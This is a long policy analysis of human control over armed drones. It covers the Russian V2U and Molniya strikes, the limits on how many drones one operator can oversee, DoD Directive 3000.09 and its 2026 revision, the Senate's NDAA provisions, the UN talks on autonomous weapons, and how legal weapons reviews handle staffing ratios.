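Software that takes over a drone for the last seconds of its flight lets it hit its target despite jamming. Saving labour cannot explain this kind of automation, because taking over for the last 10 seconds of a 15-minute flight saves the pilot about 1% of the work.

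An army can keep a drone connected to its human operator by trailing an optical fibre behind it, which jammers cannot disrupt. CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, reduces the payload and limits endurance. The army then keeps human control by giving up explosives and flying time rather than by spending more on wages.

A shortage of pilots favours automating the journey, which takes up most of their time. At Lasar's Group, the software handles the journey and the pilot lines up the strike. Jamming instead favours systems like the Molniya, on which the operator chooses the target and the software can complete the strike.

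Jamming also weakens some rules more than others. A force can still follow a rule that a person must approve the target before the drone reaches the jammed area. Supervision by exception, in which the drone strikes unless the operator objects, needs a working link until the strike. If jamming cuts the link, the operator cannot object, even with only one drone to watch.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U goes further than the Molniya, because it may choose targets without a person. It is a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead of about 3 kilograms, and Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. In Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, Ukrainian military intelligence calls its key feature the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". The evidence is stronger for some claims about the drone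 than for others:

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| It carries a computer that can run image-recognition software | Parts from recovered drones, which Ukrainian intelligence photographed | Strong |
| Later versions have no link to an operator | Ukrainian examinations of drones intercepted in October and November 2025, which CSIS reports | Fairly strong, but from one side in the war |
| It selects its own targets | Ukrainian intelligence, the software on board and the missing link | Moderate |
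| Seven of them together chose to attack vehicles and people in May 2025 | One Ukrainian specialist's account | Weak |

Without a communications link, nobody can give the weapon orders during the flight, but someone could still load a target's location before launch, as with older missiles. CSIS therefore writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

The fourth claim concerns a May attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk. Serhii Beskrestnov, who inspects captured drones and works closely with the Ukrainian military, said that a group of V2U drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, circled and then attacked. CSIS treats the episode as documented, but an operator could have ordered the attack, because V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems and early versions allowed a person to fly them manually. Long War Journal adds that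 Russia may have programmed the drones to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets, because soldiers on both sides use such vehicles.

Removing the V2U's modem also removes the need for a pilot, so doing so could save labor as well as protect the drone from jamming. CSIS attributes the change to jamming, which can't disrupt a drone that uses no signal. Russia's wider plans don't suggest an effort to do without people either. CSIS reports that the government expects to need a million specialists in unmanned aircraft by 2030, including those in civilian work.

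A strike on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia is a better-documented case of software failing near civilians. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that a Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module and no radio antenna, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*.

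The Insider reports that operators had directed the drone to that particular petrol station, although some coverage called it fully autonomous. On the final approach, the software reportedly searched for propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise, and failed to steer around a building. People chose to attack a place where civilians were likely to be, and the software then missed. A person watching the video might have steered around the building, but would probably still have hit the petrol station.

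### The Ukrainian rule on approval

Ukraine appears to have kept its formal requirement for human control. The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by UNITED24 Media, an outlet with links to the Ukrainian government. But the article also says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The ban may be an internal instruction rather than a published policy, which would make any later change hard for outsiders to notice.

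At least one reported attack did not meet that standard. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone. He said they hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, but his account is the only public evidence. The attack may also have come before the rule, in which case it was not a violation.

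The ministry's language has become more permissive. Focus quotes it as saying that algorithms now handle critical combat tasks, including the "autonomous" engagement of targets, while humans keep some control. The ministry counted more than 70 systems using AI or computer vision in August 2026 and wants every frontline drone to have these features. Operators still make the final decision on a target, according to the same report.

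Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. He argued that an operator who overrules it and turns out to be right gains nothing. His objection applies to operators who approve targets that software has marked, as Swarmer's do. It applies much less to an ordinary FPV team, where the navigator and pilot find the target themselves and software only helps them hit it.

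Nobody can yet say whether pilots with several drones make more mistakes than pilots with one. Operators who lose the link also lose the video, so a mistaken strike may leave no record. Kokhanovskyy's colleagues had to send piloted drones to Bakhmut to find out what the first ten had hit. Investigators could examine the Zaporizhzhia drone because it crashed in a city that Ukraine controls, but Ukrainian investigators cannot reach the wreckage when a Ukrainian drone hits the wrong person behind Russian lines. Each government also has more reason to publicise the other's errors than its own. Lasar's Group could compare its strikes before and after it gave each pilot five bombers, if it kept the recordings, but it has little reason to publish the results during the war.

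## What the written rules require, and whether any sets a staffing minimum

Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous attacks may exist only as an internal instruction, but the main American rule is public. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) sets no number of operators, no limit on an operator's workload and no minimum time for a decision. Some of its clauses on design, training, testing and review could make it harder for a commander to give each operator many more drones. How much harder depends largely on what the military recorded when it tested the weapon.

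### What falls outside the directive

The directive covers armed systems with some autonomy, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

These exclusions matter because a strike often involves more than one machine. Suppose one operator watches twenty unarmed scout drones and passes targets to an artillery battery that fires ordinary shells. The directive covers neither the scouts nor the shells, so its standard of human judgment does not protect the overloaded operator. The law of war still applies to the strike. Software that only recommends targets to analysts may also fall outside the directive, depending on whether officials count it as part of a weapon system.

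CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, the directive could also cover the analysts who watch drone video. At present, the military could halve the number of these analysts without changing anything the directive regulates.

### Which kind of floor each clause sets

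Of the four kinds of floor, the directive lacks only a number.

| Subject | What the directive requires | Kind of floor | Does it limit the number of drones per operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Performance standard, undefined | Barely, since the duty concerns the equipment |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | Performance standard | Indirectly |
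| Controls | Trained operators can readily understand them and switch functions on and off | Performance standard | Only if the tests use a full load of drones |
| Training | The service certifies that operators can exercise judgment | Required review | No |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts | Performance standard | Yes, if the trial uses the planned ratio |
| Senior approval | Three officials verify the weapon before development and again before fielding | Required review | Yes, at the time of approval |
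| Use in the field | Commanders use the weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval | Performance standard, carried over from the tests | Yes, if the records state a ratio |
| Care | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon follow the law of war and rules of engagement | Liability | Only after something goes wrong |

The design clause is the most quoted, but it is probably the weakest basis for a staffing minimum. It requires that weapons "be designed to allow" judgment. A console that lets an operator properly study each target meets that wording whether the operator has four drones or forty, even though an operator with forty has no time to do so.

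The clause on the limits of an attack gives some protection against a shortage of operators. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or get more input from the operator before continuing. If eight drones ask one operator for input at the same moment and each request takes 3 minutes, the last drone waits 21 minutes and may not continue until it gets an answer. The shortage would then cause the force to miss targets, but it would not remove human control. This protection applies only when a drone reaches the limits its commander intended, so it will rarely apply if the commander sets a wide area and a long time.

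The testing rules could protect judgment too, because the directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. If an overloaded operator approves a strike on the wrong vehicle, that is a failure testers should look for. Under the definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not never engaging a target. That is reasonable, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable, and nothing obliges them to publish their decision.

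The directive has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy, but it calls for no matching threshold for the person who supervises the autonomy. The under secretary must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, which officials could choose to read as including the operator's workload.

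### Exemptions and waivers

Most armed drones that a force might now spread across fewer operators are semi-autonomous, since a person is supposed to select each target. They therefore don't need the approval in which three senior officials verify that the controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow judgment.

Exempt weapons are still subject to the rules on design, training, testing and legal review, whichever purchasing route the service uses, so a cheap drone bought through a fast-track programme must still be tested. The Pentagon's acquisition guidance must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt. The services would need the approval they had skipped before they could add a mode in which the drones chose their own targets. This requirement is the directive's main defence against an unnoticed switch from control by consent to control by exception.

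The same defence gives a force a reason to keep a token approval. If a person nominally selects every target, the weapon stays semi-autonomous and avoids the senior review, even if operators approve forty targets an hour without looking at them. A force that admits nobody has time to select targets needs the signatures of three senior officials.

The waiver, which one of the reviewing officials must request, covers only the senior review. It does not cover the design standard, the testing rules or the duties of commanders. A weapon that received a waiver would still need trials and trained operators, but no senior official would check that they were adequate before the weapon was used in war.

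### When the ratio changes after approval

A later budget may staff at 1:12 a drone that the service tested at 1:2.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if a modified version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The list does not include the number of operators. New software that made 1:12 possible might count as a change of algorithm, but if the service kept the same software and assigned fewer people, nothing on the list would have changed.

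The best protection is a duty placed on combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or field. They must use these weapons "in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine" and approval. If every trial used one operator for two drones, a commander who assigned one operator to twelve would struggle to argue that this was consistent with testing. A military lawyer or squadron commander could cite the clause to object.

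The argument has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the test report recorded the ratio and how busy the operators were, and the directive does not expressly require either. Second, use must also be consistent with doctrine and tactics, which the services and the Joint Staff write themselves. If a new manual set the ratio at 1:12, that ratio would be consistent with tactics, though still not with the original tests.

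That makes the targeting guidance of April 2026 important, even though it only predicts that AI will initiate actions "with human monitoring". If later doctrine treated monitoring as the normal human role, the standard for proper use would change without any amendment to the directive. A person can plausibly claim to monitor thirty drones, and that claim is harder to test than a claim to have judged thirty targets.

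Monitoring after fielding might catch a change in staffing. For weapons that go through senior review, officials must verify that someone is watching for changes in the operating environment, data and "use" that could contribute to failures. A sixfold rise in the number of drones per operator is surely a change in use. For weapons exempt from that review, the general monitoring duty covers changes to the system's design or its operating environment but does not mention use.

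The question could arise under Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same purpose unless a "material change" creates new risk. Anyone seeking a new review after a staffing cut would have to argue that having fewer operators was a material change. The memorandum offers some support for that argument because it counts delivery as a success only once operators can use the system lawfully and safely, and it lists personnel and training among the conditions for that.

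### The rules that do govern crew size

Crew size is part of human systems integration, the area of weapons acquisition that plans how many people a system needs, how to train them and how much work they can handle. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, sets the general policy. It makes the programme manager, the official in charge of buying a system, responsible for this planning. The aim is to get the best performance from people and equipment together while holding down costs over the system's life.

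These rules can protect an operator from overload. Engineers who measure workload may find that one person cannot handle eight drones, and the manager may then add a crew member or simplify the controls. But the policy covers trucks and radios as well as weapons, and it protects the system's performance rather than the operator's judgment. If a trial counts targets destroyed, drones lost and minutes taken, an operator who approves everything the software proposes could easily pass. To protect judgment, the trial would have to include targets the operator should refuse.

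Large programmes have also traditionally needed a manpower estimate, which forecasts how many people the service will need to operate, maintain, support and train for the system. The estimate helps Congress and the service see a cost that the purchase price leaves out, but it does not oblige anyone to supply that many people.

The tradeoff between crew size and money appears in lifetime cost. Suppose a force keeps 240 drones in the air at once, on a single shift. With one operator for every four drones it needs 60 operators, and with one for every twelve it needs 20. At roughly $120,000 per soldier per year, the smaller crew saves $4.8 million a year, so software that cost $20 million would pay for itself in a little over four years. This calculation puts no dollar value on human judgment, so judgment affects the result only if a policy already rules out one operator for every twelve drones.

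Several people could set a staffing minimum, but none has to. A service can make crew size a key performance parameter, which the programme must meet and its manager cannot relax alone. But the service could set that parameter as a maximum to save money, rather than as a minimum. After the weapon is fielded, service headquarters decide how many posts to fund, and commanders decide who sits at which console at a given time.

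For drones, part of this work now goes through a new office. National Law Review reports that the Pentagon's manager for unmanned systems will coordinate with the services on manpower and requirements and recommend how to shift investment between programmes. Because this office will see both the price of the drones and the number of people planned for them, it is the obvious place to set a tested limit on the ratio of drones to people, or to raise it.

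### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The update is to take account of rapidly changing AI capabilities and ensure the adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Respect for the chain of command concerns who may give orders and does not limit how many machines one subordinate can supervise.

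No reliable report of a new directive had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline, so outsiders can still hold the Pentagon only to the 2023 text. The delay may be due to careful drafting, disagreement or slow paperwork.

Within days of the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that he also objected to the "compressed" timetable itself. Compressed testing is the danger most relevant to staffing. A short trial at low tempo would show that one person can run ten drones, and a weapon could pass it without any change to the phrase "appropriate levels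 of human judgment".

The yearly review makes the rule easier to tighten or loosen. CSIS points out that the directive has never before had a fixed cycle of revision. Under the old arrangement, just over ten years passed between versions, and anyone who wanted to loosen the rule had to reopen the whole document. With an annual review, the Pentagon could add a few words to make staffing one of the changes that trigger a new senior review. It could also relax one clause a year, in steps too small to attract much attention.

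Some limits on autonomous weapons came from companies instead of the government, and a dispute in 2026 showed how little such limits bind a government that wants them removed. The Pentagon asked Anthropic, an American AI company, to accept contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The company refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth then moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Although the dispute did not concern operator ratios, a supplier's terms would also be a poor place for a staffing minimum, since the government can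 change suppliers.

### The Senate's version

Unlike the White House, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the standard into a bill. Its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, completed on 10 June, would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association reports that the text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

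The Senate text uses the directive's phrase about judgment and also leaves it undefined, but its other wording is stricter. The directive's design clause requires weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgment. The Senate text would require the Pentagon to ensure that they do exercise it, and would require that systems be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can take ultimate responsibility for the use of force. A weapon could meet the directive's design clause even if its operator approved everything without reading it, but it would be much harder to argue that the operator had exercised judgment.

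The committee also tried to define what human judgment requires. Systems would have to permit supervision, let people intervene or end an attack, give controllers adequate data and allow a return to manual control. The bill would codify the existing senior review. None of these provisions sets a number of operators or a maximum workload. An operator could have "adequate monitoring data" on thirty drones and no time to read it.

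The bill's record-keeping provisions may be the most useful ones for the question of staffing. The Pentagon would have to keep the data and logic behind target selection and maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill as reported does not specify that these records include the number of vehicles per operator. If they did, investigators could compare error rates at ratios of 1:2 and 1:10. That evidence doesn't exist for Ukraine, and the simulator studies provide only hints of it.

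The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous and AI technology, so it is not an attempt to slow the weapons down. It also assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, which the administration's budget would cut by two-thirds. Another section would create a command for robotic systems, with its own career fields and authority to run operational tests. Dedicated careers would help staffing, but testing by the command that wants the weapons is a weaker safeguard than testing by another organization.

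In early December, Congress had not yet settled whether these committee provisions would become law. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that House and Senate leaders were still working on a common text. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* said on 2 December that the talks were in their final stretch and that leaders might attach the act to a government funding bill. Neither reported whether the clauses on autonomous weapons had survived.

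If the clauses are dropped, they may well return. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a US law firm's briefing. Coons may leave his defence post to chair the Foreign Relations Committee. Republicans on the committee accepted the language once, so its chances probably depend less on the change of majority than on the views of the House and the White House.

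### Britain and the United Nations

British policy sets no numerical minimum either. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence accepted that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need human involvement suited to the context. It added that this could mean supervision in real time or limits that people set on the system beforehand. The second option describes how many weapons already work, and it fits cases where the facts are stable, such as a ship alone at sea. It also separates control from staffing. If setting limits in advance is enough, one person could set them for a hundred drones, and the ratio of people to drones would no longer measure control. Much would then depend on how long the limits stayed valid. For example, limits set for an attack on a tank column may no longer fit if the column scatters before the swarm arrives.

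States have discussed an international rule on lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

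Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It had wanted states to act on a call made by 163 countries in a General Assembly committee the month before.

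The Red Cross proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricting the rest. Such bans have an advantage over standards of judgment because a budget office cannot weaken them gradually. But they would not settle the staffing question. A weapon whose operator selects each target would presumably fall outside a ban on autonomous weapons, so the ban would add to the incentive for token human approval, as the American senior review does.

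The requirement that a human check certain AI-identified targets, which American and Russian diplomats reportedly struck from the draft in September, would have come closer to a staffing rule. The work of checking grows in proportion to the number of targets, and a force that took the duty seriously would need enough people to do it. The provision may return during the next two years. Unless it set a minimum length or thoroughness for each check, a state could still comply by spending two seconds on each target.

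### Whether the standard needs a number

Defenders of a standard without numbers have good reasons. The right ratio differs greatly between weapons. In simulators, one operator could redirect a dozen cruise missiles already in flight, while an ordinary FPV drone in Ukraine needs its own pilot and navigator. A universal limit of four weapons per operator would rule out the missiles, which operators managed acceptably, but would permit four simultaneous attacks in a crowded town, which one operator probably could not manage acceptably. Planners can also treat a limit as a target, so if the rule allowed ten drones per operator, they would soon staff for ten.

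A fixed staffing minimum would also block improvements. Lasar's Group, the Ukrainian bomber unit, gave each pilot up to five aircraft by letting software fly the journey, while the pilot still lined up each strike. A rule written a few years earlier requiring one pilot per armed drone would have forbidden this without protecting anybody. The American directive, by design, lets a service raise the ratio after showing by testing that better software lets one person judge more targets well.

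An undefined standard gives way first because it competes with a budget in dollars, a delivery date and a fixed number of posts, all of which are defined. An officer who says that 1:8 is unaffordable can prove it from a spreadsheet. A colleague who says that 1:8 leaves too little human judgment has no figure to cite and will usually lose the argument, even if both act in good faith.

In 2021 the Pentagon issued six principles for "responsible AI". When the Government Accountability Office asked officials on ten military AI projects about them, four said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the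 principles came in a memo, "so it's not a department instruction".

The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps. The department's budget was also growing at the time, so the survey cannot show what happens when budgets shrink. It does suggest that officials under pressure to deliver can leave a loosely worded principle out of the technical requirements. Directive 3000.09 is stronger than a memo, but its central phrase is just as hard to turn into a requirement a contractor must meet.

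A numerical staffing minimum does not guarantee adequate staffing. Air Combat Command's emergency level of 8.5 crews per drone patrol failed because there was no consequence for falling short of it.

A rule could fix the time for a check and leave the ratio free. If *t* is the number of possible targets an hour across the whole group of drones, *m* the minutes a proper check takes and *u* the highest share of an operator's time that checks may fill, then:

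operators needed = (*t* × *m*)/(60 × *u*), rounded up

If twenty drones each report two possible targets an hour, operators have 40 to check. At 3 minutes each, the checks take 120 minutes. If operators can spend at most 70% of their time on checks, each has 42 minutes an hour, so the force needs three. On a quiet patrol where the same drones report 10 possible targets an hour between them, one operator is enough. One operator can also cover all twenty drones at the higher rate if software cuts a proper check to 1 minute and trials with planted errors show that operators still catch the mistakes. Those results would justify the higher ratio of drones to operators.

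The Pentagon could set a staffing minimum without putting a number in the directive. Each weapon's approval would record the length of check and the workload at which operators passed the trial, and the directive would add any departure from those conditions to its list of changes that require a new review. Exempt weapons have no senior approval, so their figures would have to go in the test report and the operators' certification. Budget pressure would then shift to the trial, where a service short of operators would have a strong reason to argue that a check needed only 1 minute instead of 3.

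## What legal weapons reviews examine

Besides the trials, a legal weapons review could limit the number of drones per operator. The review is a lawyer's opinion on whether a new weapon, or a new way of using one, is lawful. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the Pentagon buys needs one, including the armed drones that skip senior approval. If these reviews covered staffing, a service would have to go back to its lawyers before giving each operator more drones. In practice, the lawyers mainly ask about the weapon and its effects.

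### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A method of warfare is, roughly, a way of fighting rather than a piece of equipment.

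The United States has not joined the Protocol. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, note in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, that lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind even states outside the treaty. They argue that states' other promises, such as those to respect the law of war and not to use unlawful weapons, still imply a duty to review weapons.

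American weapons reviews are older than the treaty. During the First World War, Army lawyers found a new armour-piercing ammunition lawful, although pilots hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if they were captured. Formal procedures date from 1974, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's (2017) answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

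American lawyers review weapons because Pentagon policy requires it, and that policy is narrower than Article 36. As of 2017 it did not specifically require a review of new methods of warfare or of military doctrine, but the department said a lawyer reviewing a weapon would often consider any new method proposed for using it. The gap matters for staffing because giving an operator ten drones instead of one looks more like a new method than a new weapon.

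### How an American review runs

The Pentagon has no single procedure for legal weapons reviews. Normally the office developing or buying the weapon sends a file to the staff of its service's Judge Advocate General, the top uniformed lawyer. The U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018), an instruction that binds its personnel, calls for this as early as possible, and always before anyone uses the weapon in operations. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) also covers off-the-shelf and rapid fielding purchases, so an attack drone bought in a hurry still needs a review.

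The file differs between services:

| Service and rule | What the lawyer receives | Information on crews |
|---|---|---|
| Army, 1979 regulation (replaced in 2019) | General description, mission, intended effect on the target | None listed |
| Navy, 2011 instruction | Parts, functions, accuracy, effects, test results, and exactly how the Navy will use the weapon | The "manning level required for its use" |
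| Air Force, 2018 instruction | Description including guidance, types of target or concept of operations, expected effects | None listed |

The lawyer then answers three questions from the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal handbook:

1. Would the intended use cause superfluous injury, meaning suffering beyond what military necessity justifies?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a class that the law bans, such as lasers designed to blind?

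If the weapon passes, the lawyer checks for legal restrictions on that particular type and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement.

To decide whether a weapon is indiscriminate, an Air Force lawyer considers whether it "is capable of being directed against a specific military objective". A drone with a working camera and an accurate warhead easily meets this test. Suppose it hits the right truck when its operator studies the video for three minutes. The drone still has that capability when the operator has nine other drones to watch, even if the operator no longer has three minutes to study the video.

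The lawyer has limited power over what happens after the review. The U.S. Department of Defense told the Stockholm institute that a reviewing lawyer, acting alone, generally could not attach conditions to a weapon's use. When the institute asked whether the lawyer's decision was binding and whether anyone could appeal against it, the department replied to both questions that the lawyer provides an opinion and that acquiring an unlawful weapon would be inconsistent with policy. On paper, this makes a finding of illegality hard to ignore, but the department did not say who could overrule the lawyer. A recommendation to limit the number of drones per operator would also be easier to set aside than a finding that the weapon was illegal.

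### The rules that mention crews

Of the three files, only the Navy's explicitly refers to crew size, in its line on manning. That line records how many people the weapon requires, not how many it takes to judge its targets properly, and none of the lawyer's three questions depends on it. It is useful mainly as a record. If the file states that each drone needs one operator, a lawyer who later finds one operator flying ten can point to the difference.

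The U.S. Air Force instruction does not address workload, crew size or ratios. Advocates of a wider review could cite its glossary, because the Air Force reviews "weapon systems" as well as weapons, and the glossary defines a weapon system as the weapon together with all related equipment, services and *personnel* required for self-sufficiency. But the definition comes from a general military dictionary, and the list of what a review must contain does not mention people.

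Parties to the Protocol have a broader duty, but it does not necessarily require them to look at crews. Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI, as quoted in The Cove, commits its forces to reviewing "all new weapons, means and methods of warfare". The policy's summary of Article 36 does not specify what counts as a method. In Britain, serving military lawyers do the reviews and do not normally publish their opinions. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a 2006 guide for states, advised lawyers to judge a weapon together with the way its users are expected to employ it. That advice would support asking about staffing, but does not require it.

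The Pentagon also keeps its legal opinions confidential, partly to protect classified information and trade secrets. A lawyer may have discussed an operator's workload in one of them, but outsiders could not tell.

### A drone reviewed at 1:1 and flown at 1:10

Suppose lawyers reviewed an armed drone on the assumption that each operator would fly only one. Two years later, new software lets the drones plan their own routes and hold formation, and the service assigns ten to each operator. The operator still approves every target. At the illustrative rate used earlier, checking targets took 10% of the operator's time before the update and now takes all of it.

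Whether a software update requires a new legal review depends partly on what counts as the weapon. The Air Force's definition excludes launch platforms, including aircraft, and the Navy's 2011 rule did the same. On a Reaper, the weapon is therefore the missile, which the update does not change. A one-way attack drone carries its warhead into the target, so the drone itself is presumably the weapon, and new software modifies it.

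| Rule | What calls for a new review | Does the move to 1:10 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's law of war directive, as the Lieber Institute describes it | A new or modified weapon | Probably, if the drone is the weapon and the update changes it; not if only the staffing changes |
| Army regulation, as the Lieber Institute describes it | Soldiers modify a fielded system and substantially change its intended use or expected effects | Doubtful, because the targets and the warhead are the same |
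| Air Force instruction | A modified weapon, or a use that earlier reviews did not reasonably contemplate or authorise | Arguably, even without new software |
| Navy instruction of 2011 | The Navy acquires or develops a weapon | Doubtful, though the original file would show the crew size |
| Article 36, for parties | A new weapon, means or method of warfare | Yes, if a ratio counts as a method |

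The type of update also matters. Software that changes which objects the drone recognises as targets affects its use, so a lawyer would have good grounds to review the weapon again. Route-planning software affects only how the drone reaches its target, so it is much easier to treat as minor. Yet route planning allowed Lasar's Group in Ukraine to give each pilot up to five bombers. An update can therefore multiply an operator's workload while giving lawyers little reason for a new review.

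The Air Force's clause on uses that earlier reviews did not contemplate is the best American basis for a new review, but it has a procedural weakness. The instruction makes the service's acquisition chief responsible for getting these reviews done, and the lawyers act when a programme office asks them to. A wing commander who is short of pilots changes the roster without going through the programme office. Unless somebody tells that office, the lawyers receive no request, even if the new ratio falls squarely within the clause.

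Directive 3000.09 has its own list of changes that reopen a senior approval, and that list leaves out staffing too.

### Is a ratio part of the weapon or part of its use?

The argument for including the ratio of drones to operators is that the operator of a semi-autonomous drone tells a soldier from a farmer by watching the video, so the operator's attention is part of what makes the weapon discriminate. If an engineer downgraded the camera until faces and tools were blurred, a lawyer would want to review the drone again. Giving the operator a tenth of the time to watch the video could make it just as hard to tell soldiers from farmers.

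American practice gives this argument some support. The U.S. Department of Defense said in 2017 that if lawyers receive a weapon's intended concept of employment, they should generally check it against the rules on targeting. A plan for one person to approve strikes by ten drones over a town is a concept of employment. Lawyers in states that have joined the Protocol can go further, because Article 36 covers methods of warfare and requires them to consider the circumstances of use.

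The opposing argument is that a review judges whether forces can use a weapon lawfully, and that commanders are responsible for using it that way. The Air Force instruction explicitly exempts reviewers from addressing legal issues of employment and requires the unit or person using the weapon to comply with the law. A rifle does not need a new review when sentries work longer shifts. A lawyer in Washington also cannot know whether a drone will patrol an empty strait or a crowded city, and a 1:10 ratio of operators to drones might be harmless over the strait and reckless over the city. Reviewers could not keep up if every staffing change counted as a new method of warfare.

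Pentagon policy also requires legal advisers at every level of command, and the most senior operational commanders must have them check plans and rules of engagement. These advisers know more than a weapons reviewer does about the place, the enemy and the crew.

The opposing argument describes current American rules correctly. Its weak point is assuming that the adviser in the field will have time to make up for what the reviewer left out. The legal adviser in The Cove's scene had thirty seconds. If a force multiplies its drones and strike requests, the adviser will receive more requests too, and an adviser who examines each strike separately may never consider whether the crew is large enough for all of them.

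Letting commanders set the ratio of drones to operators also creates a legal problem. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. A commander with one operator for ten drones can argue that a longer check was not feasible with the people available. Some lawyers would reply that a force cannot use a shortage it created as an excuse. The service should settle that dispute before it buys the drones, but reviewers who ignore staffing would not raise it.

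The Air Force instruction gives reviewers one opening to raise the number of operators, because it lets them note issues with how a weapon would be used that could affect an investment decision.

A reviewer could also write the assumption into the opinion, stating, for instance, that the drone is lawful as described, with an operator who checks no more than 14 possible targets an hour. At three minutes a check, that takes up 70% of the operator's time, the workload at which performance tends to fall. Having the operator check more targets an hour would then be a use the earlier review did not cover, and the existing Air Force text would call for a new review. The lawyer would only be recording the facts on which the opinion rests, not imposing a condition. But the programme office would have to supply evidence about workload, which is not on the Air Force's list of required information.

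### Ten days for a counter-drone weapon

Hegseth's September memorandum generally gives reviewers ten days to complete legal reviews of weapons that shoot down drones, according to the Pentagon release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. This is a change from 2017, when the Pentagon told the Stockholm institute that it had no fast track for legal reviews, even when it bought weapons urgently.

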